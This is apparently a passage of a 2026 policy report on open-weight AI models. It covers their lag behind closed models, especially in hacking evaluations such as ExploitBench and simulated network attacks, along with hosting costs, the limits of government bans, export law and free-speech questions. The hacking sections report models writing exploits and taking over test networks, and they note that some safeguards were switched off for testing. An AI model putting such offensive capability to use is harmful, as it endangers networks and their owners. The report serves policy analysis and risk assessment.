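Finally, all these measurements compare open models only with closed models that testers can access. Closed developers hold some models back, sometimes for months, so open models are further behind the developers' internal models.

### Hacking

Governments have studied open-weight models' lag in hacking more closely than their lag in any other area. Since nobody can withdraw weights once they are published, this lag is the time defenders have to fix their systems, with the help of the best closed models, before attackers can download an equally capable model.

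AISI used two kinds of test in its July 2026 study. One consisted of 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, at all levels of difficulty. In the other test, models had to carry out a long attack on a simulated company network, and the lag was nearly seven months. AISI considers this result weaker, because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks a particular hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan.

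The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research got a similar figure of 5.7 months using 291 tasks. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched in AISI's tests dated from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had ever seen, and the institute warned that it could not predict from its estimate how soon open models would repeat them.

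Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026 with strong benchmark results. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. A week later, a joint assessment by the British and American institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) reported much poorer results for hacking.

The first part used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model is told about a flaw and must write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. It gets credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the browser to running any code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to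 The Decoder. Kimi K3 did not reach the final stage on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20.

The second part reused AISI's earlier simulated network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven of ten.

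The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison shows what the models can do rather than what the public could do with them. The public may be able to do more with Kimi K3, since its own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The network also had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in. Even so, one success in ten means that anyone with suitable hardware can now run a model that sometimes takes over a small, badly defended network without help.

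The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker here than on general tests. That would make sense, because the public versions of the American models have safeguards against helping with hacking, so a developer who copies their answers would get few good examples of it. According to 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary on the Chinese news site iFeng, Moonshot denies that it built Kimi K3 by distillation and says the improvement came from its own changes to the model's design. Another possible explanation for the weakness is that Moonshot put more work into other skills.

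Another Chinese developer, Zhipu, soon did better with GLM-5.3, which it launched in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described it as close to the American models. If the House Homeland Security Committee's report is right that Zhipu's newest model is comparable to Mythos Preview, an open model reached that level of skill within about five months. Kimi K3 had been far below that level in July.

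Epoch AI's own work gives this some support. On 29 October it reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. This is easier than finding a new flaw, because a fix shows an attacker where the flaw is. But ExploitBench also tells the model about the flaw, and Kimi K3 produced no complete exploits on that test. The two tests used different browsers, so their results are not exactly comparable.

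Epoch nevertheless estimated on 16 October that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in hacking overall. This is compatible with the House finding, since Mythos Preview dates from April, about six months before Epoch's estimate. An open model can match the best closed model of the spring and still be half a year behind, because closed developers have kept improving their models.

Hacking scores may now be a weaker measure of what open developers can do. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write exploits before releasing its weights. A long lag in hacking could therefore reflect a developer's caution, and might disappear if a less cautious developer released an equally strong model.

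### Is the lag shrinking or growing?

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap between open-weight and closed models is shrinking fast. They divide the history of language models into three periods, each beginning with a breakthrough by a closed developer, and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each period. By their account, this time has halved with each new period. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model. In the current period, which began with models that work as agents, open models took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2.

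Three periods are not much to base a trend on, and six months is well over half of 8.5. A bigger problem is that closed developers keep releasing new models. SemiAnalysis found that OpenAI and Anthropic now release a model every 51 days on average, compared with every 120 days in the previous period. At those rates, a lag of 8.5 months covered a little over two releases, and a lag of 4.8 months covers almost three. Open models are catching up with any given closed model sooner, but more new closed models have come out by then. Each release may, however, be a smaller improvement than it used to be.

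Whether open models appear to be catching up or falling behind also depends on the starting date. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since shrunk a great deal. The WeirdML team found that the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, less than a month after V3, and then grew on both public and private benchmarks.

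Evidence on general ability suggests that the lag changed little in 2026. Epoch estimated it at four months in the spring, yaroslavvb at 3.4 months in June and Raschka at 93 days in December, though they used different indices. On private benchmarks, the lag was growing when the WeirdML team measured it, and nobody seems to have repeated the measurement since. In hacking, AISI found that the lag had clearly shrunk, from six to ten months for most of 2025 to four to seven months in July 2026. Epoch's October estimate of six to seven months comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the lag has grown again.

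The gap varies a good deal within a year because good open models appear only every few months. In April, *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put the best ones six points behind GPT-5.5. By October the gap was 12 points, after two months in which Chinese developers had released no major model and American developers had released several. Kimi K3.1 Pro then scored 55, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Six weeks later the gap was back to 11 or 12 points, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026).

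The April figure isn't strictly comparable with the later ones. Kimi K3 scored 57 in July and its improved successor only 55 in October, so Artificial Analysis must have made the index harder in between. But even without the April figure, the lead varied widely. A politician who looked at the index in late October would have concluded that the American lead was almost gone, while one who looked in early December would have concluded that it was as large as before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

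## What does it cost to run a near-frontier open-weight model?

Renting enough chips to run one copy of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 costs about $28,000 a month. Most individuals can't afford that, but a medium-sized company could, and the expense would be negligible for a government. Serving a million users at once would take thousands of copies, and few companies or countries have enough chips for that.

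### Why one copy fills eight chips

At the usual 16 bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the company uses 4-bit numbers instead. Rounding a finished model's weights this coarsely tends to make the model worse, so Moonshot rounded them during the later stages of training, which let the model adapt. At half a byte each, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes.

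The downloadable file is somewhat larger, at 1,561 gigabytes according to Spheron, a company that rents out chips. This is because the 4-bit format also stores a scaling factor for each small group of weights, and parts of the model use more precise numbers.

K3 uses only a small part of its weights for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. According to Moonshot AI's description of the model, about 104 billion weights, or 3.7 percent of the total, act on each token. Nearly every layer contains 896 separate blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router selects 16 of them for each token. K3 therefore does only about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 104 billion weights.

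This doesn't save memory, because the next token may need different experts. If the router picked at random, each expert would have a 1 in 56 chance of being used for any given token. After 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs, fewer than one expert in 200 would still be unused. Real routers don't pick at random, but Moonshot trained this one to spread the work evenly. An operator could keep the experts on a disk and load them when needed, but each token uses 52 gigabytes of weights, which a fast solid-state disk takes almost four seconds to read.

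The chips also need working memory, mainly to store a record of the text so far, so that the model doesn't have to process it all again for each new token. Moonshot limited this memory too, by keeping the record the same size in 69 of the 93 layers however long the text becomes. In *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run*, Dugan (2026) estimates that one user with a million-token text needs about 15 gigabytes for the record, plus 60 gigabytes for other overheads. Dugan writes for DigitalOcean, a cloud company that rents out chips and sells access to Kimi K3.

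Nvidia's B300, one of its newest chips, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them have 2,304. Eight of the slightly older B200s have 1,536, which is 25 gigabytes too few to load K3's weights. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the team behind vLLM, a widely used free program for running models, recommends a machine with eight B300s or eight of AMD's comparable MI355X chips as the easiest way to run K3, but warns that the model barely fits on one.

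Older chips also work if there are enough of them. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a deployment guide, lists two machines with eight H200s each as a tested set-up, while Nvidia's instructions specify 32 H200s. The H200 can load 4-bit weights but has to convert them before calculating, so the 4-bit format saves memory without increasing speed. The United States now licenses the H200 for sale to China.

### Why Moonshot recommends 64

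Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips with fast connections between them. The model can run on fewer, but each answer costs less on a larger group.

One reason is memory. Once the weights are loaded, eight B300s have about 740 gigabytes left for users' texts. Sixty-four B300s also store the weights only once, so they have nearly 16,900 gigabytes left, which is almost 23 times as much room with eight times as many chips. The real gain is smaller, but still large, because operators duplicate some parts of the model across chips for speed.

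The other reason is that a chip spends much of its time reading weights from memory. If 50 users need the same expert at the same moment, the chip can read that expert's weights once and use them for all 50. Each token uses only 16 of the 896 experts in a layer, so an operator needs hundreds of simultaneous users before most experts have several tokens to process. The expert a token needs is usually on a different chip, so the chips must constantly pass tokens to one another, which requires fast connections.

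So a company with many customers can produce tokens more cheaply than one running the model only for its own staff. This gives the largest operators an advantage even though everyone has access to the same weights.

### Renting chips or paying per token

The cheapest suitable machine Dugan found has eight AMD MI350X chips and costs about $4.76 per chip per hour. That is $38 an hour, or about $27,800 a month, whether or not anyone uses the model. Sixty-four chips at the same rate would cost about $222,000 a month. The hourly rate comes from one vendor, and other chips may cost more. The model's size, the eight-chip minimum and the token prices below match what Moonshot and vLLM publish.

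A customer can instead send requests to a company that already runs the model. At launch, Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At that price, a customer spending $27,800 a month on output would get 1.85 billion tokens, or about 700 per second around the clock.

One person can't use that many. vLLM measured a top speed of 370 tokens a second for a single user, on sixteen of Nvidia's newest chips. This used a small helper model that guesses several tokens ahead, so that Kimi K3 can check them all at once. Without the helper, the speed was 118 tokens a second. A single user running the faster set-up nonstop would get output worth $14,600 a month at Moonshot's price, but renting the chips would cost $55,600 a month at Dugan's rate.

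A group of users can reach 700 tokens a second, because one eight-chip machine serves many requests in parallel. Dugan estimates that its memory can hold about 40 requests of a million tokens each, or 300 of 128,000 tokens each. A heavy user might consume 50 million tokens a month, worth at most $750, so renting chips starts to save money at about 37 such users.

But Dugan's calculation counts only output, and programs that write code read far more than they write. If such a program reads 20 tokens for each one it produces, and the host has already processed 90 percent of those input tokens in an earlier request, for which Moonshot charged $0.30 per million, then each million tokens of output costs $26.40 with the input included. The break-even point falls to about 400 tokens of output a second. Processing the input also takes time on the rented chips, so the real break-even point is probably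 between 400 and 700.

### The successor, smaller models and closed ones

Kimi K3.1 Pro costs the same to host as Kimi K3 but less to use through Moonshot. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more training after the main run. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that it still has 2.8 trillion weights, 104 billion of them active. It therefore needs the same 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, though a change to some layers makes long texts cheaper to process. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights in early November. vLLM supported the model from the first day.

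Moonshot charges a third less for the new model, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. This raises the break-even point for eight rented chips to 2.8 billion output tokens a month, or more than 1,050 a second. In July, a company with 40 heavy users had a reason to run Kimi K3 itself, but on cost alone it would now do better to buy access to K3.1 Pro.

Smaller open-weight models need less hardware. In the table, each chip has 288 gigabytes of memory and costs $4.76 an hour.

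| Model | Weights | Memory for weights at 4 bits | Chips | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 0.34 terabytes | 2 | $6,950 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 0.5 terabytes | 4 | $13,900 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 0.8 terabytes | 4 | $13,900 |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 terabytes | 8 | $27,800 |

vLLM (2026) confirms that two chips of this size can hold DeepSeek's earlier models, and vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* sets that model up on four. The number for DeepSeek V4 Pro is an estimate from its size, which Fortune (2026) reports. DeepSeek V3 was the best open-weight model at the end of 2024. In less than two years, then, the hardware needed to run a near-frontier model has increased fourfold, and it may increase again if developers keep making their models larger.

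Prices have risen too. Particle.news' *Moonshot Releases Open-Source Kimi‑K2.7‑Code as Low‑Cost Coding Model* lists Kimi K2.7 Code, which has a trillion weights with 32 billion active per token, at $4 per million output tokens. Kimi K3 uses a little over three times as many weights per token, and Moonshot charged almost four times as much for it, so most of the increase could reflect higher running costs. But Moonshot later cut the price by a third for a model of the same size, so it must have either had some profit to give up or found cheaper ways to run the model.

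Kimi K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range closed model from Anthropic. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* calls it only slightly cheaper than the leading American models it came close to on benchmarks. The price gap between top models has since widened. K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). A model that is cheaper per token can still cost more per task, because some models use many more tokens than others on the same task.

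Publishing the weights also lets other companies sell access to a model. DigitalOcean offered Kimi K3 within days of its release. It charged the same as Moonshot, so competition between hosts had not yet lowered the price, but customers could already use the model without depending on Moonshot or China.

Open weights can matter when a developer withdraws a model. Moonshot will stop hosting its K2 series by the end of December 2026, according to the software directory TrustList. Companies that built products on Moonshot's hosted versions will have to switch to another model, find another host or run K2 themselves.

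### Who can afford a copy

The hardware to keep and run a copy of Kimi K3 at home costs an individual about $100,000. On Moonshot AI's discussion page for the model, one user recommends linking 16 DGX Sparks, small desktop computers that Nvidia makes for AI work, which would cost slightly more than that. A plan posted in another discussion there would cost $6,000 to $9,000 and keep the model's weights in the ordinary memory of a second-hand server. The plan's author had not yet built the machine and expected it to generate three to six tokens a second.

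The plan's price and speed both look optimistic. It assumes that 50 billion weights act on each token, half the real number. At the memory speed it gives, the server could produce at most about six tokens a second. Other users replied that the memory alone would cost far more than the plan allowed, and the prices they quoted work out to between $20,000 and $50,000. Hobbyists can run much smaller models. One participant reported running DeepSeek V4 Flash, heavily compressed, at about 15 tokens a second on second-hand servers that cost about $2,200 each.

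Hardly anyone needs a permanent copy, though. Renting a machine with eight chips for $38 an hour costs about $900 a day. Short rentals usually cost more per hour than the reserved machine Dugan priced, but even at double the rate, a day would cost less than $2,000. A criminal group that wants a copy without safeguards for a weekend can easily pay that. Its main difficulty would be finding a cloud company that does little to check its customers, or getting into someone else's account.

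A company would pay about $334,000 a year to rent eight chips, roughly the cost of employing two American software engineers. Buying 16 H200s at $25,000 to $30,000 each would cost $400,000 to $480,000, plus servers and electricity. The company would also need people who can keep the system running, since vLLM's guide rates the job as hard, and probably a second machine in case the first fails. Small companies do manage this, and Umans AI's *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how that company began serving the model on its release day, without a partnership with Moonshot, using two machines with eight B300s each.

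Many companies would have reasons to run an open-weight model themselves even if it cost more than buying access. A hospital or a bank may not want to send its records to anyone else's computers, and a manufacturer may want a model that doesn't change from one month to the next.

A hundred copies of Kimi K3 would need 800 chips, which rent for about $33 million a year. That is a small expense for a state, and in most countries an army or intelligence service could afford it. Export controls can make the chips harder to get, but a single copy needs only one new server or two older ones, which is a small quantity to smuggle compared with the hardware needed to train such a model.

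### From one copy to a million users

Costs are much higher when a government or company wants to use the model throughout an economy. Suppose a million AI agents run at once, each handling a text of 128,000 tokens. If one eight-chip machine has room for 300 agents, they would need about 3,300 machines with 27,000 chips, which would rent for $1.1 billion a year. With texts of a million tokens, only 40 agents fit on a machine, so they would need 200,000 chips at $8.3 billion a year. Those 200,000 chips would draw 300 to 400 megawatts, at 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip including servers and cooling.

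These figures are rough. Linking the chips in groups of 64 would reduce them, perhaps by half or more. But they are based only on whether the texts fit in memory. Hundreds of agents sharing eight chips would each work slowly, and an operator who wanted faster agents would need more machines.

Even Moonshot couldn't meet demand for its own model. It had to pause new subscriptions in July because it was short of compute, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Publishing the weights helped only by letting customers go to companies with spare chips.

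Chip controls affect this kind of use much more than running a single copy. The 760 or so H200s that fit under the November limit for rented data centres could run 47 copies of Kimi K3, enough for a large company but not for a country. A Chinese internet company with 10,000 H200s, about as many as several have reportedly obtained, could run 625 copies. By the same memory estimate, these would have room for 25,000 to 190,000 agents, depending on the length of their texts. The company would then have no H200s left to train its next model.

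## Can a government stop a published model from spreading?

A government cannot destroy every copy of a published model, but it can greatly reduce the use of a large model on its own territory, because most organisations obey the law and few own the hardware to run such a model. Whether that is enough depends on whom the government wants to stop.

### Why nobody can recall the weights

The weights are a file of numbers, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. Kimi K3's 1,561 gigabytes fit on a pocket-sized two-terabyte disk. Downloading them takes about three and a half hours over a fast home connection of one gigabit per second, and about two minutes between data centres with 100-gigabit links. The AI reporter Tony Peng says published weights are "shared globally in minutes" (quoted in MacCarthy 2026, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*), which is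 roughly right for large companies.

The developer of a closed model can withdraw it by switching it off. When the Commerce Department required licences for foreign users of two Claude models in June 2026, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers because it could not check every user's nationality (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Moonshot could not do the same with Kimi K3, even if Beijing ordered it to, because anyone who has downloaded the model can run it offline.

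Copies are also hard to recognise. Websites usually find forbidden files by comparing hashes, short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so someone who rounds the weights more coarsely or trains the model a little further produces a file that won't match any list of known hashes. An expert with both files could probably still show that one came from the other, because most of the weights would be nearly the same, but outsiders seldom see the file behind a finished product.

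A foreign developer is difficult to punish. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, reports that the United States put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025. The listing restricts only what others may send to Zhipu, and the company has published several stronger models since then.

Finally, private use leaves hardly any trace. When a model runs on its user's own machine, no outside company keeps a record of the questions. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that some open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device.

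### More than 170,000 variants of Qwen

Alibaba's Qwen models show how widely a published model can spread. Luong counted more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face in March 2026. By August there were 151,448, with 180 to 210 added each day, according to Constellation Research, which quotes a Hugging Face report. The number had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August, according to Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026), but it may have included copies on other platforms.

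Many derivatives are just the same model in another file format. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) excluded those, along with any downloaded five times or fewer, and still found that 69 percent of the remaining new derivatives in February 2026 came from Qwen. It identified each model's parent from a tag on the model's page, so its count would miss derivatives whose makers hid the origin by leaving the tag out.

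A government clearly can't track down every variant, but hardly anyone uses most of them. Of the almost three million models on Hugging Face at the end of July, 85.6 percent had been downloaded fewer than 200 times ever, and 1.5 percent accounted for 99.2 percent of all downloads, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese summary of Hugging Face's August report. That 1.5 percent is about 44,000 models, all on the website of one American company, so a government that wanted to make popular models harder to get could start there.

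It would then have to decide which models count as Chinese. The same summary reports that most American open models with more than 100 billion weights released between January and July 2026 were Chinese models that American companies had trained further, compressed, converted to another format or adjusted to particular chips. Banning all of these would remove much of what America publishes at that size, but exempting them would let a Chinese model back in after a small change.

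### Export law leaves out what is already public

American export regulations generally don't apply to published technology and software, meaning anything the public can get and pass on without restriction. Requiring a licence would serve little purpose if foreign buyers could get the same material from public sources, and restricting public information is open to constitutional challenge.

The Biden administration kept to this principle in its January 2025 rule on closed weights, which the Trump administration later rescinded. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) describes two further exclusions. The rule did not cover a closed model developed from a published one if the additional training took no more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 10 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. It also excluded any closed model that took less computation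 to train than the largest published model.

The second exclusion would have loosened the controls over time. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, companies could have exported a closed model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> without a licence, although it was above the rule's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. The idea was that nobody would steal a closed model if a stronger one was free to download. But computation is a poor measure of strength when algorithms improve as quickly as they have, so the exclusion could have exempted a closed model that was much better than anything published.

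The Commerce Department could narrow the exclusion of published material from export controls, as it did in 2020 for computer files that let a machine produce the main part of a gun. Those files need an export licence even when they are already online. People can still find them, but American websites that offer them to everyone risk prosecution.

A similar exception for weights would mostly affect American developers. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues that they would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open publication, and that thieves and middlemen would still get copies to foreign users. Export law governs what leaves the United States, so the government would need a different law to stop Americans from downloading a model from China.

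The president might try to ban a published model using emergency powers over foreign trade, but Congress has excluded "informational materials" from those powers. Judges relied on that exclusion in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. Whether model weights are informational materials is unsettled, so a legally safer ban would probably need a new act of Congress.

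### Are weights speech?

Any such law would have to satisfy the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues that the amendment covers what AI models write, partly because Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. In 1965, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. If readers have a right to a model's answers, a ban on the model also looks constitutionally doubtful.

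But a model's weights are different from its answers, because nobody reads a file of trillions of numbers for its ideas, and people can use the same file to write a poem or break into a computer. The title of an article on Lawfare, a website on law and national security, denies any general First Amendment right to distribute weights. The blogger Alec Muffett called this "poppycock". In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues more cautiously that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system should protect free speech anyway.

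When American states still licensed films, the Supreme Court ruled that censors had to decide quickly and had to go to court themselves to ban a film. A similar rule for AI would stop officials from blocking a release by delaying their decision. It would also require them to explain to a judge what the model could do that made it dangerous.

Even if weights are speech, a ban could survive. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices relied on Congress's fear that China would collect data on Americans, not on what people posted. Congress could not easily reuse this reasoning for open-weight models, because a model running on an American server need not send any data to China. It would need another justification, such as hidden flaws in the model or its ability to help hackers.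 A law that banned models for repeating the Chinese government's opinions would be much harder to defend.

### The fight over encryption

The US government has tried before to control software that anyone could copy. Strong encryption programs scramble messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. Until late 1996, the government classed these programs as munitions, and exporting one without a licence was a crime.

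In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon turned up abroad. Federal investigators investigated Zimmermann for about three years before prosecutors dropped the case without charges. Supporters also exported the program legally by printing its source code (the text that programmers write and edit) in books, which the export controls didn't cover. Volunteers in Europe then scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

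Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed most of the controls in January 2000, before the rehearing. Another appeals court held later that year that the First Amendment protects source code, but the Supreme Court never decided the question.

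This history is usually told as a defeat for the government, which did fail to stop copies of strong encryption software from spreading, but export controls kept strong encryption out of most foreign browsers for several years. Netscape and Microsoft wanted to sell their web browsers abroad, so they made export versions with 40-bit encryption keys, while the American versions had 128-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student found one in eight days with the computers of a few research institutes. Anyone abroad, including a careful spy, could have installed something stronger, but most people used the browser they had.

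AI models differ from encryption source code in several ways. Judges treated source code as expression because programmers write it partly for one another to read, but no one writes a model's weights by hand or can read them. A court might also accept tighter restrictions on a model that can carry out an attack than on encryption software.

Large models are also harder to print and run than the encryption software of the 1990s. Campaigners then wore T-shirts printed with a working encryption program a few lines long. Muffett's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, a response to the Lawfare article, predicted T-shirts printed with weights by 2026. This might work for a very small model, but Kimi K3 would fill more than 900 million pages even at one character per weight. Any home computer could run PGP, but Kimi K3 needs eight of the newest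 data-centre chips, so most people who want to use it depend on a company that owns them.

Another difference is that good encryption lasts for decades, whereas a model falls behind within months. People who already had PGP lost little if the government blocked the next version, but a company stuck with last year's model is soon at a disadvantage. Stopping future releases would therefore achieve more in AI than it did in encryption. But Washington has less power to stop them, because the best open-weight models are Chinese, while the encryption it wanted to control was largely American.

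### What a ban could look like

US policymakers debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Both depend on which activity the law forbids.

| Forbidden activity | Who would have to comply | What would continue |
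|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | American developers | Publication in China and elsewhere |
| Offering weights for download | Hugging Face and other sites that do business in America | Downloads from foreign sites, file-sharing networks, copies on disks |
| Selling access to the running model | American cloud companies and other hosts | Hosting abroad, private servers |
| Using the model in a business | Companies operating in America | Use of renamed or undisclosed derivatives |
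| Having a copy | Everyone in America | Most private use, since nobody would notice it |

The last kind of ban would be the most intrusive and the hardest to enforce, because the police would have to search private computers for files they might not recognise. Bans on downloads and hosting would need far less policing, because they would apply to a limited number of companies with known addresses.

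This is why Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints". MacCarthy, who wants the government to ban models that fail a safety assessment, says an American ban could reach Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, an essay on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, opposes export controls that fail to achieve their aims, but argues that firms like these, which provide access to models, are often best placed to act.

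Large companies tend to obey such laws. When the TikTok law took effect in January 2025, Apple and Google removed the app from their American stores and kept it out for almost four weeks, even though President Trump had ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law. The potential fines were enormous, and a later administration might have collected them. People who already had the app could keep using it, much as people who had already downloaded a banned model could keep running it.

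MacCarthy goes too far, though, in claiming that bad actors would have to go through Hugging Face or the big American clouds. Alibaba's platform, ModelScope, also distributes weights. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, but Chinese developers still get models from it through mirror sites, which copy its contents. The American government has less control over the internet, so it is unlikely to block access more effectively. MacCarthy concedes that the real gap is companies and data centres outside American jurisdiction, and proposes that the United States and China cooperate against dangerous models, as their police already have against child pornography and online fraud.

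The effect of a ban on hosting depends on the size of the model. A ban would hardly affect small models, because a laptop can run them. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, and those with more than 100 billion for only about 1 percent, according to theCUBE Research. But the small models are far less capable than frontier models, and no government would have much to gain or fear from a monopoly on them.

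The 1 percent also understates how much people use the largest models, because cloud companies serve many customers from a single download. Lambert and Brand therefore also looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to companies hosting models. Chinese models' share of the open-model text processed there rose from 2.8 percent to more than 70 percent in 14 months. OpenRouter is only one service, and nobody seems to have counted how many users of large open models rent and how many run their own. But given what eight chips cost, the large majority probably rent, and a ban on hosting would force them to switch models or rent abroad.

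### Whose use would fall

A government therefore can't stop copies of a published model from spreading, but it can reduce how much people use them. A ban would affect some people's use much more than others', and would often most affect the people the government had least reason to worry about.

If the aim is to keep American companies from depending on Chinese models, a ban on hosting the models and using them in business could largely work. Banks, hospitals and software firms have lawyers, auditors and customers who ask about compliance. Some firms would unknowingly or secretly use models derived from Chinese ones, but a modest number of violations would not defeat the purpose.

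A ban might do little to prevent harm from hacking, because a few attackers can do great damage. Even if it cut American use of a model by 95 percent, nearly all criminal use might continue. Security teams that obeyed the law would also lose a tool that attackers kept. The open letter on Microsoft's website makes this argument, saying that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have. The argument is weaker where closed models are better and defenders can get them, which is now true for most hacking tasks. However, some defenders cannot afford closed models or are not allowed to send them confidential data.

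MacCarthy answers this kind of objection by pointing to gun control, which improves public safety even though some criminals still get guns. But each gun has to be made and smuggled, while one person with a disk can supply a model to any number of others. The comparison works better for hardware, because a gang with the weights of Kimi K3 would still need to rent eight chips from a host willing to break the law, or run its own in secret. That would deter some amateurs, though nobody knows how many, but it would not deter a foreign intelligence service with its own data centre.

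A ban in one country would do even less to take a capability away from a rival state, which could keep using its copies. This is reassuring for anyone who fears a global monopoly, because once a developer has published a model, no company or government can regain sole possession of its capabilities. But a closed developer that is ahead keeps its lead in whatever the published model can't do until someone publishes a better one.

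## Can a closed model be kept from foreign rivals?

In June 2026 the American government cut off all foreigners from the two strongest Claude models within hours, which shows that it can stop access to a closed model. But its order also cut off Americans, and it lasted less than three weeks. While a model is on sale, rivals can acquire part of its ability by training their own models on its answers. They would have to steal the weights to get all of it.

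### A rule that nobody enforced

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published on 15 January 2025, added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to the list of controlled technology. The rule controlled only the weights, so foreigners could still have used a listed model over the internet. It mattered more to companies that wanted to store weights in data centres abroad. It also affected foreign groups that might train a model in the United States through a local subsidiary and then take the weights home. The bureau told American cloud companies to watch for such customers, according to Faegre Drinker (2025).

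Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to the GAO, Congress's auditor. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would drop the rule, which it never enforced. The rule remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it. Morrison Foerster notes that the list entry for model weights was also removed.

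The rule would have missed some frontier models anyway, including Claude models that, according to Jared Kaplan, stayed below its threshold. Most developers would also keep their weights from competitors without a law requiring it.

### What set off the order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations that use it to defend their systems.

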